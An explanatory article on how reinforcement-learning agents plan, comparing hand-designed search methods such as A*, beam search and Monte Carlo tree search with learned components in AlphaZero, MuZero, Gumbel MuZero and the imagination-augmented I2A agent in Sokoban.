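# How agents learn to plan: learned planning procedures compared with fixed search methods

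## What does a planner have to decide, and how do fixed search methods decide it?

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out the likely results of actions before taking them. A program that plans needs a model of its environment, a function that takes a situation and an action and returns what comes next. Game-playing programs have planned this way since the 1950s. For most of that time, people wrote the whole procedure by hand, specifying which moves to examine, how far ahead to look and how to use the results to choose a move. Around 2017, researchers, many of them at DeepMind in London, began to train agents that learn parts of this procedure from experience. By 2026, the idea had spread to language models and to agents that generate images of possible futures.

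The planning procedure has to come from somewhere other than the model. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) notes that a model can evaluate a plan but "does not prescribe how to construct a plan". In chess, the rules are a perfect model, but they don't specify which of some thirty legal moves to consider first or when to stop looking ahead.

### States, actions and values in Sokoban

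In Sokoban, a puzzle Hiroyuki Imabayashi designed in 1981, a worker walks around a warehouse one square at a time and pushes boxes onto marked storage squares. The worker can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck, and if the corner is not a storage square, the puzzle can no longer be solved. Many researchers have tested their planning agents on Sokoban because one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the mistake becomes apparent.

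The puzzle also illustrates the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A state is the arrangement of the worker and the boxes at one moment. The actions are moving up, down, left and right. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, for instance 1 for pushing a box onto a storage square and a small penalty for every step. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in a given state.

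A value function estimates the total reward still to come. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the value of taking action a in state s, and following a given policy afterwards, as the expected sum

Q(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.729. An agent with exact values for the best possible policy would have no need to plan, since it could take the action with the highest value in every state. Real estimates are rough, and they tend to be worst in positions like Sokoban's, where two states that differ by one square can have very different futures.

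A world model predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that many researchers now apply the term more loosely to general-purpose simulators of the physical world, but the narrow sense is the one that matters for planning. In Sokoban, the rules can serve as the world model. In other problems, an agent may have to learn one from data.

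Moerland and colleagues point out that a program can query a model about any state, in any order. In the real environment, an agent can act only from its current state. A box pushed into a corner of the real warehouse stays there, but in the model the same push takes one imagined step, meaning one call to the world model, and the program can then return to the state before the push and try something else. A rollout is a chain of imagined steps, each starting from the state that the last one predicted.

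### Planning before acting, and training on imagined data

Agents use world models in two ways. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to choose an action in its current situation. In background planning, it uses the model to generate training data for a policy or value function, then applies what it has learned when it acts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, but its account of decision-time planning does not require an explicit world model.

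Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, is the classic background method. Murphy (2024) describes its simplest version in *Reinforcement Learning*. After each real move, the agent adjusts its table of values based on the result and records that result in its model. It then picks several state-action pairs it has tried before, looks up in the model what followed them, and adjusts the table in the same way for each. The agent uses the table to choose its next real move, but occasionally moves at random to explore.

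Dreamer, a family of agents that began in 2020, applies the same principle with neural networks. Its policy trains on rollouts inside a learned world model. The 2025 version, DreamerV4, learned its model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, copied the players' behaviour to get a first policy, and then improved that policy entirely inside the model. Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, had a similar model but planned at decision time by searching for a promising sequence of actions, taking the first one, and searching again.

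Decision-time planning can be slow because it searches before every action, as Murphy observes, and background planning avoids the delay by moving the work into training. But decision-time planning allows fast adaptation if the model is accurate, according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) found that decision-time planning did worse than background planning when both were used in their classical forms. With modern versions, it did as well or better, both when the agent learned its model as it went and when it had to transfer to a new task.

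Some systems combine the two. DeepMind's MuZero searches before each move and also trains on the results of its searches. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that in most environments, the search helped mainly through its effect on training. Planning before acting still raises the question of procedure most directly, because the agent must plan from a particular state with a limited number of imagined steps.

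### The four decisions

In Sokoban, a player can move in four directions, so there are more than a trillion possible sequences of twenty moves. A planner can simulate only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs a way to choose which ones.

Every planner needs a search policy, which is a rule for picking the next state and action to imagine. It also needs a way to judge the states its model returns, since rollouts usually end long before the puzzle does. It must then combine many imagined outcomes into one choice of action, a step called aggregation. Finally, it needs a rule for when to stop searching. People often set a search budget, which limits the number of imagined steps or simulations before each real action.

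Moerland and colleagues use a finer division, separating, for example, the number of rollouts from their depth. They examined fourteen well-known algorithms from planning and reinforcement learning and found that each includes a choice for every item on the list, whether or not its designers considered that item. In fixed search, people write both the search policy and the aggregation. Pascanu and colleagues name three examples, A*, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, which differ greatly in how they handle the four decisions.

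### A* and beam search

A* dates from 1968 and looks for the shortest path to a goal. It keeps a frontier, which is the set of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each state on the frontier, it adds the length of the path so far to a heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the length that remains. It always explores the state with the lowest sum. Suppose length in Sokoban is measured in pushes. A state that took 4 pushes to reach and needs an estimated 6 more has a sum of 10. Another that took 7 pushes and needs an estimated 2 more has a sum of 9, so A* explores it first. When two paths lead to the same state, A* keeps the shorter one. It stops when a solved state has the lowest sum on the frontier.

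A* finds an optimal solution if the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. In Sokoban, the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest storage square is admissible, because no box can get there in fewer pushes. But this heuristic does not detect dead ends. A box in a corner two squares from storage adds only 2 to the sum, even though it can never be moved, so A* can spend a long time exploring positions that have no solution. Writers of Sokoban solvers add special tests for these positions. A* also has to store the frontier and a record of explored states, which grow with the search and do not fit in memory for larger problems.

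Beam search limits memory use by keeping only a fixed number of states, k, at each depth. It simulates every action from each kept state, scores the resulting states, and discards all but the best k, where k is called the beam width. The search ends at a set depth or when it reaches a finished solution, and it returns the best sequence it still has. It never revisits discarded states, so the result depends on how accurate the scores are when it discards them.

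A small tree in which the agent makes two moves illustrates the danger. An evaluation function estimates the value of the position after the first move, and the only reward comes after the second.

| First move | Estimate after first move | Second move | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | Left | 0.4 |
| Left | 0.7 | Right | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.6 | Left | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.6 | Right | 1.0 |

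With a width of one, beam search compares 0.7 with 0.6, keeps the left branch and discards the right, which contains the path worth 1.0. The best result it can then find is 0.5. With a width of two, it would keep both branches and find the path worth 1.0, but it would need six imagined steps instead of four. Such cases are common in Sokoban. Pushing the nearest box straight onto its storage square improves any score based on distance, even when that box then blocks the corridor the others have to pass through.

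### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) never permanently discards an option. It builds a tree of imagined states and stores a visit count N(s,a) and a mean result Q(s,a) for each action a it has tried in state s. It uses these statistics to divide its effort between actions that look good and actions with little data. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes the version in which a neural network estimates values. In that version, one simulation runs as follows.

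1. Selection. Starting from the present state, the search follows the most promising action at each state in the tree, according to the statistics, until it comes to a state that it has not evaluated before.
2. Expansion. It adds that state to the tree as a new leaf.
3. Evaluation. It estimates the value of the leaf, either with a trained value function or by playing on to the end with some simple policy, such as random moves.
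4. Backup. It goes back up the path and updates every action along it. If R is the return from that point, meaning the discounted rewards on the way to the leaf plus the discounted value of the leaf, then Q(s,a) moves to Q(s,a) + (R − Q(s,a)) / (N(s,a) + 1), which is the new average. The visit count goes up by one.

After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the most visits from the current state. Visit counts are more reliable than mean results, because a high mean may come from one or two lucky simulations.

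The selection step needs a rule for what "most promising" means. The best-known rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. It picks the action with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c·sqrt(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

where N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen an action in state s, and c is a constant that people set. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is a bonus for neglect: it shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others. An action with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search tries everything once. The formula comes from the study of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler faces the same conflict between playing the best machine so far and learning about the rest.

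Suppose c = 1, action A has a mean of 0.6 after 6 visits, and action B has a mean of 0.5 after 2. Then N(s) is 8 and ln 8 is about 2.08. The score of A is 0.6 + sqrt(2.08 / 6), or about 1.19. The score of B is 0.5 + sqrt(2.08 / 2), or about 1.52. The search tries B next, despite its lower mean, because two visits give little evidence of its value. If that simulation returns 0, the mean of B falls to 0.33 and its score to 1.19, while the score of A rises to 1.21, so the search returns to A.

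The same rule lets MCTS find the path that beam search discarded. Suppose MCTS runs on the small tree above with c = 1 and no discount, trying left before right wherever it has tried neither. The first two simulations evaluate the left branch at 0.7 and the right at 0.6. The third goes left and finds 0.4, which lowers the left branch's mean to 0.55. The fourth goes right and finds 0.2, which lowers the right branch's mean to 0.4. The fifth goes left and finds 0.5. The left branch now has three visits and the right has two, so the right gets a larger bonus and scores higher, at 1.30 against 1.27. The sixth simulation goes right and finds the reward of 1.0. After a seventh, the right branch has four visits and a mean of 0.7, the left has three visits and a mean of 0.53, and the agent moves right.

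On a tree with four endings, simulation saves no work, since exhaustive search would have needed only six imagined steps. Averaging can also mislead the search. The result of 0.2 lowered the right-hand branch's average, although a sensible agent would never make the second move that led to it, and with a budget of five simulations the search would have moved left. More simulations reduce such errors, and with UCT the choice converges on the best action in the long run, but an agent with a tight budget cannot run enough simulations to rely on this.

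| Decision | A* | Beam search | MCTS with UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to imagine next | All actions from the frontier state with the lowest sum of past and estimated cost | All actions from the k states kept at this depth | The path with the highest UCT scores, down to a new state |
| How to judge the result | Heuristic estimate of remaining cost | Any scoring function | Value function, or playing on to the end |
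| How to combine results | Cheapest known path to each state | Best k survive, the rest go | Average return for each action; most visits wins |
| When to stop | A solved state has the lowest sum | Set depth or finished solution | Set number of simulations, or time runs out |

Of the decisions in the table, judging results was the first to be learned. Deep Blue, the first computer program to defeat a world chess champion, used an evaluation function that people had designed. DeepMind's AlphaZero later replaced this kind of function with a trained neural network but kept a form of MCTS. Guez and colleagues remark that such training usually doesn't account for how the search will combine the network's estimates. Programmers continued to make the other decisions for longer. An MCTS designer typically picks one value of c and one number of simulations (Moerland and colleagues list 1,600 per move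 for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo) for every position, even those where the right move is obvious.

### Why choosing what to imagine is hard to train

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, works well when the network replaces the aggregation rule. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the final error, by multiplying derivatives backwards through every operation between that weight and the error. This works for aggregation because a network that takes in imagined states and rewards as numbers and outputs action probabilities has a derivative at every step.

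Backpropagation, however, gives the search policy no signal about whether another choice would have been better. The policy chooses from a list of options, which are to imagine from one state or another, or to stop and act. A small change in a weight shifts the probabilities of the options slightly, but the option picked either stays the same or switches to a different one. The derivative of the error is therefore zero where the choice stays the same and undefined where it switches.

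Policy gradients get around this by working on the probabilities. The agent samples a choice, waits to see what reward follows, and then makes the sampled choice more likely in proportion to that reward. For a choice z with probability π(z) and a subsequent reward R, the basic version, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction

R · ∇ log π(z)

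where ∇ log π(z) is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of z fastest. Averaged over many samples, this equals the true slope of the expected reward. Nothing in the formula requires a derivative of the reward itself, so it does not matter that the choice was discrete or that the consequences ran through a whole search.

A slope estimate from a single sample can be far off. Suppose a planner chooses between imagining from state X and from state Y, and a single weight θ sets the probability of X to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is now 0.5. Picking X leads to a reward of 1 and picking Y to 0. The true slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p) = 0.25. A sample of X gives an estimate of 0.5 and a sample of Y gives 0, so the estimates average to the true slope, but each is off by 0.25. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of 0.5, helps, and in this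 toy case both samples then give exactly 0.25.

A baseline removes only part of the noise in a real search, because so many choices precede each reward. Pascanu and colleagues used REINFORCE to train the component that decides whether to imagine or act, with at most a handful of imagined steps per action. Guez and colleagues calculated that in a full tree search with M simulations, the number of internal choices behind one real action grows at a rate between M log M and M². A single reward at the end then carries very little information about any one choice, and they judged the plain REINFORCE estimate noisy enough to need a new method of assigning credit.

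## How much of the planner do AlphaZero and MuZero learn?

AlphaZero and MuZero are the standard examples of fixed search with learned parts. MuZero learns more of its planner than AlphaZero does because it also learns its world model, but people designed the search procedure in both.

### From learned judgement to a learned model

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero uses one neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

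AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, choosing each move by tree search. Every position in a finished game then comes with the search's move probabilities π and the eventual result z. Training changes the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the real result, and the other term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

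In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of the 100 games they played. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which shows how far a learned policy can narrow a search. These figures don't measure the difference in computation, because AlphaZero ran a large network on specialised chips for each position.

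AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to compute the next position, rule out illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search tree with a learned model. MuZero's model has three functions:

- Representation turns recent observations, such as video frames, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
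- Dynamics takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- Prediction takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation as a hidden state and feeds in the next five actions the agent took. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted policy with the search's policy, and the predicted value with the return that followed. The training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the screen or the board, so the model can drop details that affect no reward, value or policy. This leaves more of the network's capacity for details that matter to the plan.

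MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record average score on 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's approach had no simulator to search with. MuZero uses the rules only to list the legal moves in the real position. Deeper in the tree, the search may include illegal moves or continue past the end of a game, but the network learns to give such moves almost no probability.

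### Which numbers in the selection rule are learned?

Both programs choose which action to follow in the tree with PUCT, a relative of UCT that adds a learned policy. In MuZero's version, the search picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + c(s) · P(s,a) · sqrt(N(s)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where c(s) = 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652)

P(s,a), the prior, is the probability that the policy network gives the action. Q(s,a) is the mean result so far, which a fixed rule computes from learned values and rewards. MuZero rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The search simply tallies the visit counts N. People chose the constants, and c(s) rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 after 800 visits.

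The prior makes PUCT far more selective than UCT, which tries every action once. Suppose a state has had 16 visits. Action A has a prior of 0.7, a mean of 0.5 and 12 visits, so it scores about 0.77. Action B has a prior of 0.25, a mean of 0.45 and 4 visits, so it scores 0.70. Action C has a prior of 0.05 and no visits. MuZero starts unvisited actions at a mean of 0, so C scores 0.25. If the means of A and B stay the same, the search won't try C until the state has had nearly a hundred visits. This saves simulations if the policy network is right about C, but if the network is wrong, a search with a budget of 50 simulations can't correct the error because it never tries C.

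| Part of the planner | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next state and reward | Rules of the game | Learned |
| Value of a new state | Learned | Learned |
| Prior over actions | Learned | Learned |
| Formula for what to imagine next | Fixed (PUCT) | Fixed (PUCT) |
| Combining results | Fixed (averages, then visit counts) | Fixed (averages, then visit counts) |
| Number of simulations | Set by people | Set by people: 800 in board games, 50 in Atari |

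### Search as a way to improve the policy

After the last simulation, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root, the current state, into a policy

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

where the temperature T sets how strongly the most-visited action dominates. MuZero samples its real move from π and later trains the policy network to imitate π. This is distillation, and it makes the search work as an operator, a fixed procedure that takes in a policy and returns a better one. The improved network supplies better priors, the next search starts from them, and the cycle repeats. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this arrangement expert iteration.

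MuZero Reanalyze, a variant in the original MuZero paper, repeats the search on stored games with the latest network to produce new training targets. With 200 million frames per Atari game, it reached a median of 731% of human performance, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent trained on as little data. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to agents that learn only from a fixed dataset.

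Why should visit counts make a good policy? Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution to a well-defined problem, which is to find the policy y that maximises

Σₐ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

KL(P, y) measures how far y departs from the prior P, and λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. The solution therefore stays near the prior with little search and follows the Q values with more. PUCT was not originally derived from this problem.

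The approximation is poor when there are few simulations. With five simulations, visit counts can express probabilities only in steps of one fifth, and a good action found on the last simulation gets a single visit however high its value. Grill and colleagues computed the exact solution from the Q values and used it for acting, searching and training. On a simulated cheetah running task, their agent did well at every budget from 5 to 50 simulations, while the standard version's performance depended heavily on the budget.

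### Redesigning the search for small budgets

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, went further and sought a guarantee that the action the search recommends is worth at least as much, on average, as one drawn from the policy network. Common shortcuts don't provide this guarantee. Suppose three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the network yields an average value of 0.2. A search that uses two simulations to examine the two most probable actions and then takes the better one yields 0, because it never examines the third action.

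Their agent, Gumbel MuZero, adds a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's probability and examines the n actions with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing n different actions at random from the policy. It then recommends the examined action with the highest

g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a))

where σ is any increasing function. Without the last term, the winner would be an ordinary sample from the policy. With the same g(a) in both steps, adding σ(Q(a)) can change the winner only to an action of equal or higher value, so the result cannot be worse on average. In the example, two draws include the third action about 49% of the time. With the heavy weight that Gumbel MuZero puts on values in Go, the search almost always picks that action when it appears, and the average rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

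When simulations outnumber the sampled actions, Gumbel MuZero uses Sequential Halving, which repeatedly discards the weaker half of the actions. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, each action gets about 3 visits, then the best 8 get about 6 more each, and the halving continues until two remain. For training, Gumbel MuZero uses a target computed from the Q values instead of visit counts. It gives unvisited actions an estimate of the policy's average value, so they are neither favored nor penalized for being unvisited.

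In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, but Gumbel MuZero learned with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero. Its policy-improvement guarantee assumes correct action values, which no trained network supplies, so the Go results are the better reason to trust the method. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) adopted Gumbel search with a learned model for exact combinatorial optimisation, because the number of possible actions can be large relative to the number of simulations.

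Two successors from late 2026 address weaknesses in the operator. Gumbel MuZero scales all the Q values at a state by the visit count of the most-visited action, so it gives an estimate from one visit as much weight as an estimate from fifty. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that changes an action's probability less when that action's estimate is uncertain. In 9×9 Go, the new rule raised Gumbel AlphaZero's rating by about 108 Elo points, enough to win roughly 65% of games against the original. The lead grew to 277 points with an added network output that estimates the value of each action separately. The original agent got worse with the same addition, which suggests that the extra estimates help only if the search allows for their errors.

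The other successor deals with robot control, where actions are continuous and a search can examine only a sample of them. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) extended MuZero to such problems in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*. Later agents often draw candidate actions from a bell curve, then refit the curve to the winning candidate. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that refitting tends to widen the curve, which makes movements jerky. Its method instead divides each dimension of the action into 31 bins. It searches 8 candidates with 16 simulations, shifts the probabilities towards the winner and searches once more. On three simulated humanoid tasks, it beat a bell-curve agent that used the same amount of search by about 139 to 150 points. It trailed the best rival on crawling, sitting and balancing tasks. Four rounds of search worked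 no better than two.

Among other recent variants, *TransZero* (2025) expands many branches of the tree in parallel, and *OptionZero* (2025) plans with learned options, which are courses of action that last several steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes from Gumbel MuZero that the search procedure is "an algorithmic object, not a fixed black box". In the Gumbel line of work, however, researchers redesigned the search rule by hand and gave it to the agent.

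### Where does planning help?

If search improves the policy during training, a trained agent may gain little from searching. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, using eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Pacman with random mazes, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three physical control tasks. The control tasks were to swing up a double pendulum (Acrobot), make a cheetah run and make a humanoid stand.

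MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose actions during training and to choose actions at test time. Researchers tested variants of MuZero with different uses switched off. The minimal variant looked one step ahead to compute targets and otherwise chose actions directly from the policy network. On a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is full MuZero, its median score was 46.7. The table gives the scores of three other variants, none of which searched at test time.

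| Task | Full search for targets only | Full search for acting in training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Toy Pacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

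Search helped mostly during training, by providing better targets and by leading the agent to better situations to learn from. But two tasks were far below the median of 90.3. Without search at test time, the agent kept only a third of its score on Acrobot, and its share of Go games won against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, fell from 72% to 40%.

Hamrick and colleagues then limited the depth of the search during training and measured how well the policy network performed alone. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Deeper search was better in Go and Sokoban, but even there a search two steps deep trained a reasonably strong policy. In the toy Pacman game, deeper search hurt performance. They also tried using PUCT only at the root and sampling from the policy network below it, and found no clear effect outside Go. The number of simulations mattered in every task, but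 in many tasks performance fell again when there were too many.

The generalization results were weaker than the usual arguments for planning would suggest. Giving trained agents up to 625 simulations per move helped in Acrobot and Sokoban, but the median score across tasks was 4.7 points below the baseline. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator added only about 2 points, so model error cannot fully explain the weak results.

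In a test with breadth-first search, which examines every action at each depth, performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator, which suggests that the value function was at fault. The value network had trained mostly on states that the policy tends to visit, and it could badly overrate others. Breadth-first search visited those other states and chose actions by the highest estimate, while MCTS mostly avoided them because of its policy prior. In unfamiliar Pacman mazes, search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations and hurt performance beyond that. Search with the simulator did somewhat better, but still fell far short of an agent trained on those mazes.

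*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) later supported the finding about shallow search in Atari. It matched MuZero's Atari results with an agent that learns a model during training but acts directly from its policy network. In Go, Hamrick and colleagues' agent did not learn with few simulations, but Danihelka and colleagues' Gumbel MuZero learned with only two per move in training, which shows that the earlier failure was a limit of the operator and not of the game. Gumbel MuZero still used 800 simulations per move when tested, so the result does not show that a Go player can do without search.

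### What is left to learn?

An agent that has learned its model, policy and value function could still learn what to imagine, how to interpret it and when to stop. PUCT uses only a mean value, a visit count and a prior for each action. It doesn't account for how reliable the model is in a given state, or for what can be learned about one branch from searching another. Averaging has the same limitation, since a value estimate for a state the network has never encountered counts as much as one for a familiar state. Oren and colleagues' rule accounts for some of this uncertainty, but uses a formula fixed in advance.

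In *Finding the Time to Think*, the agent learns its search budget but still uses an AlphaZero-style search. The 2020 experiments suggest that learning the rest of the procedure would help little in tasks where a trained policy already acts well without search. It could help more where search still matters at test time, as in Go, or where extra simulations do harm because the model or the value function is wrong.

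## Can an agent learn to interpret imagined futures, even when its model is wrong?

A learned world model makes mistakes, and they build up in a rollout because each imagined step starts from the last prediction. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, a five-step rollout has a 77% chance of being right throughout, and a fifteen-step rollout has a 46% chance. Searching for the best predicted result makes the problem worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that the search tends to pick futures where the model's predictions are too optimistic, so it can select plans that would fail in reality.

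Some designers limit the effect of model errors by keeping rollouts short, or by training several models and giving less weight to predictions on which they disagree. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, introduces I2A, an agent that uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to turn rollouts into a decision. The network learns from real rewards how useful the rollouts are.

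### How I2A turns rollouts into an action

I2A plays Sokoban from 80-by-80-pixel images. Its world model predicts the next image and the reward from the current image and an action. The researchers first trained this model on games played by a partly trained agent, then froze it. Before each real move, I2A goes through five steps.

1. Branching. It starts one rollout for each available action. This version of Sokoban has five actions (presumably the four moves and standing still), so there are five rollouts.
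2. Continuation. After the first action, a small network called the rollout policy picks the imagined actions. Each rollout normally lasts five steps, so one real move takes 25 imagined steps.
3. Encoding. A convolutional network, which scans images for local patterns, processes each predicted image. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory, takes in the results along with the predicted rewards. It reads from the last step back to the first and condenses each rollout into 512 numbers.
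4. Aggregation. The agent places the five sets of numbers end to end, which gives a list of 2,560.
5. Decision. Another convolutional network processes the real image without any help from the model. The final layers combine its output with the 2,560 numbers and produce a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value.

Reading the rollout backwards imitates the backup step of MCTS, although Weber and colleagues found that the order made little difference. The design doesn't require the LSTM to add up rewards. The encoder can pass on information such as a box getting stuck, or part of the puzzle being solved without any reward.

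I2A learns from its real actions by policy gradient, with its value estimate as the baseline. Backpropagation passes the gradient through the final layers to the LSTM and the convolutional networks. The rollout policy, which chooses the imagined actions, learns by distillation instead of policy gradient. It is trained to imitate I2A's full policy, much as AlphaZero's network is trained to imitate its search. Each rollout therefore shows roughly what the agent would do after a given first action. The rollout policy is an imperfect copy and somewhat more random than the full policy, which Weber and colleagues thought might add useful variety.

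I2A learns how to aggregate its rollouts, but its designers fixed the pattern of those rollouts. It always imagines every action once, to the same depth, and never returns to a promising state. In DeepMind's announcement, *Agents that imagine and plan* (2017), Pascanu, Weber and colleagues describe agents that adapt the number of rollouts to the problem, but those agents use a companion design, not I2A.

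### Results in Sokoban

Each episode used a newly generated level with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid, so agents could not memorise solutions. They received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a storage square, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. The table shows the share of levels they solved after about a billion steps of training.

| Agent | Levels solved |
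|---|---|
| Standard agent without a model | Under 60% |
| Larger standard agent | 70% |
| I2A, five-step rollouts | 85% |
| I2A, fifteen-step rollouts | Over 90% |

The larger standard agent had slightly more parameters than I2A, so size does not explain the difference. Extra computation doesn't explain it either. In a control experiment, Weber and colleagues replaced the world model with a function that returns the current image unchanged, so each rollout just repeated that image. This "copy-model" agent had the same trainable network as I2A and did the same amount of processing, but it performed far worse.

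Another variant had a model that predicted images but not rewards. It learned more slowly, but after three billion steps it solved close to 80% of levels, more than the standard agent solved with the same amount of training. The encoder can therefore learn to judge a rollout largely from the predicted images.

Longer rollouts worked better, with diminishing returns as the length rose from one step to three, five and fifteen. A solution takes about 50 moves, so even the longest rollouts usually stop well short of the end. They can still reveal a push that the agent could never undo. Weber and colleagues used five steps in most experiments because fifteen made the agent much slower.

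I2A also needed less experience than the standard agents. It overtook them after about 300 million frames, including the fewer than 100 million used to pretrain its model. But its lead depends on which agent it is compared with. In a later rerun reported in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), I2A solved 84% of levels, while a plain convolutional network solved 92%.

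Weber and colleagues then took agents trained only on four boxes and gave them levels with one to seven.

| Boxes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2A | 99.5% | 97% | 92% | 87% | 77% | 66% | 53% |
| Standard agent | 97% | 87% | 72% | 60% | 47% | 32% | 23% |

With seven boxes, I2A solved 53% of levels, nearly as many as the standard agent solved with four. I2A already led at four boxes, so the rate of decline is more informative. From four boxes to seven, I2A kept about 61% of its success rate and the standard agent about 38%. The world model probably helped, because the result of a push depends almost entirely on the neighbouring squares, however many boxes are elsewhere.

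### What happens when the model is poor?

The Sokoban model was too accurate for these results to show much about how I2A copes with errors. Weber and colleagues therefore trained a second model with fewer parameters. Its rollouts deteriorated visibly, with boxes and other objects vanishing or appearing twice. I2A trained with this model did about as well as it had with the accurate one. It finished slightly ahead, which they attributed to random initialisation, though they could not rule out that the noise had helped training.

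For comparison, they built an agent that used the same kind of rollouts with a fixed aggregation rule. It added up the predicted rewards in each rollout, added the estimated value of the last state, and chose its first action a with probability proportional to

exp( (r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + V(last state)) / δ )

The agent learned the value function V, the rollout policy and the temperature δ, which sets how strongly it favours the highest total. With the accurate model, it performed about as well as the standard agent. With the poor one, its performance collapsed, even though the researchers had chosen the best rollout length for each model.

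A single model error can make such a rule favor the worse action. Suppose δ is 1, and two actions have true totals of 1.0 and 0.2. The agent picks the better one 69% of the time. Now suppose the model mistakenly draws a second copy of a box on a storage square in the rollout for the worse action, raising that rollout's total by 2. The agent now picks the better action only 23% of the time. The rule cannot discount the false box because it treats every predicted reward and value as correct.

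I2A's encoder learns from the results of real moves. If phantom boxes don't go with higher real rewards, training does not push it to favour rollouts that contain them. It can also rely on the first few predicted images, where errors are small, and ignore the later ones. Weber and colleagues suggest that it does this, but did not inspect the trained encoder to check.

The fixed-rule agent also lacked I2A's path from the real image to the decision, so the experiment did not isolate the encoder. But that path alone cannot explain I2A's result, because an agent that ignored its rollouts should have done no better than the standard agent, and I2A did much better with either model. The evidence for the fixed-rule agent's collapse is weaker, because each of its curves came from a single training run, while the I2A curves averaged the best three.

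I2A also trained with the same flawed model it used when tested. It had hundreds of millions of steps to learn that model's faults, and the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to a model that began to fail in a new way.

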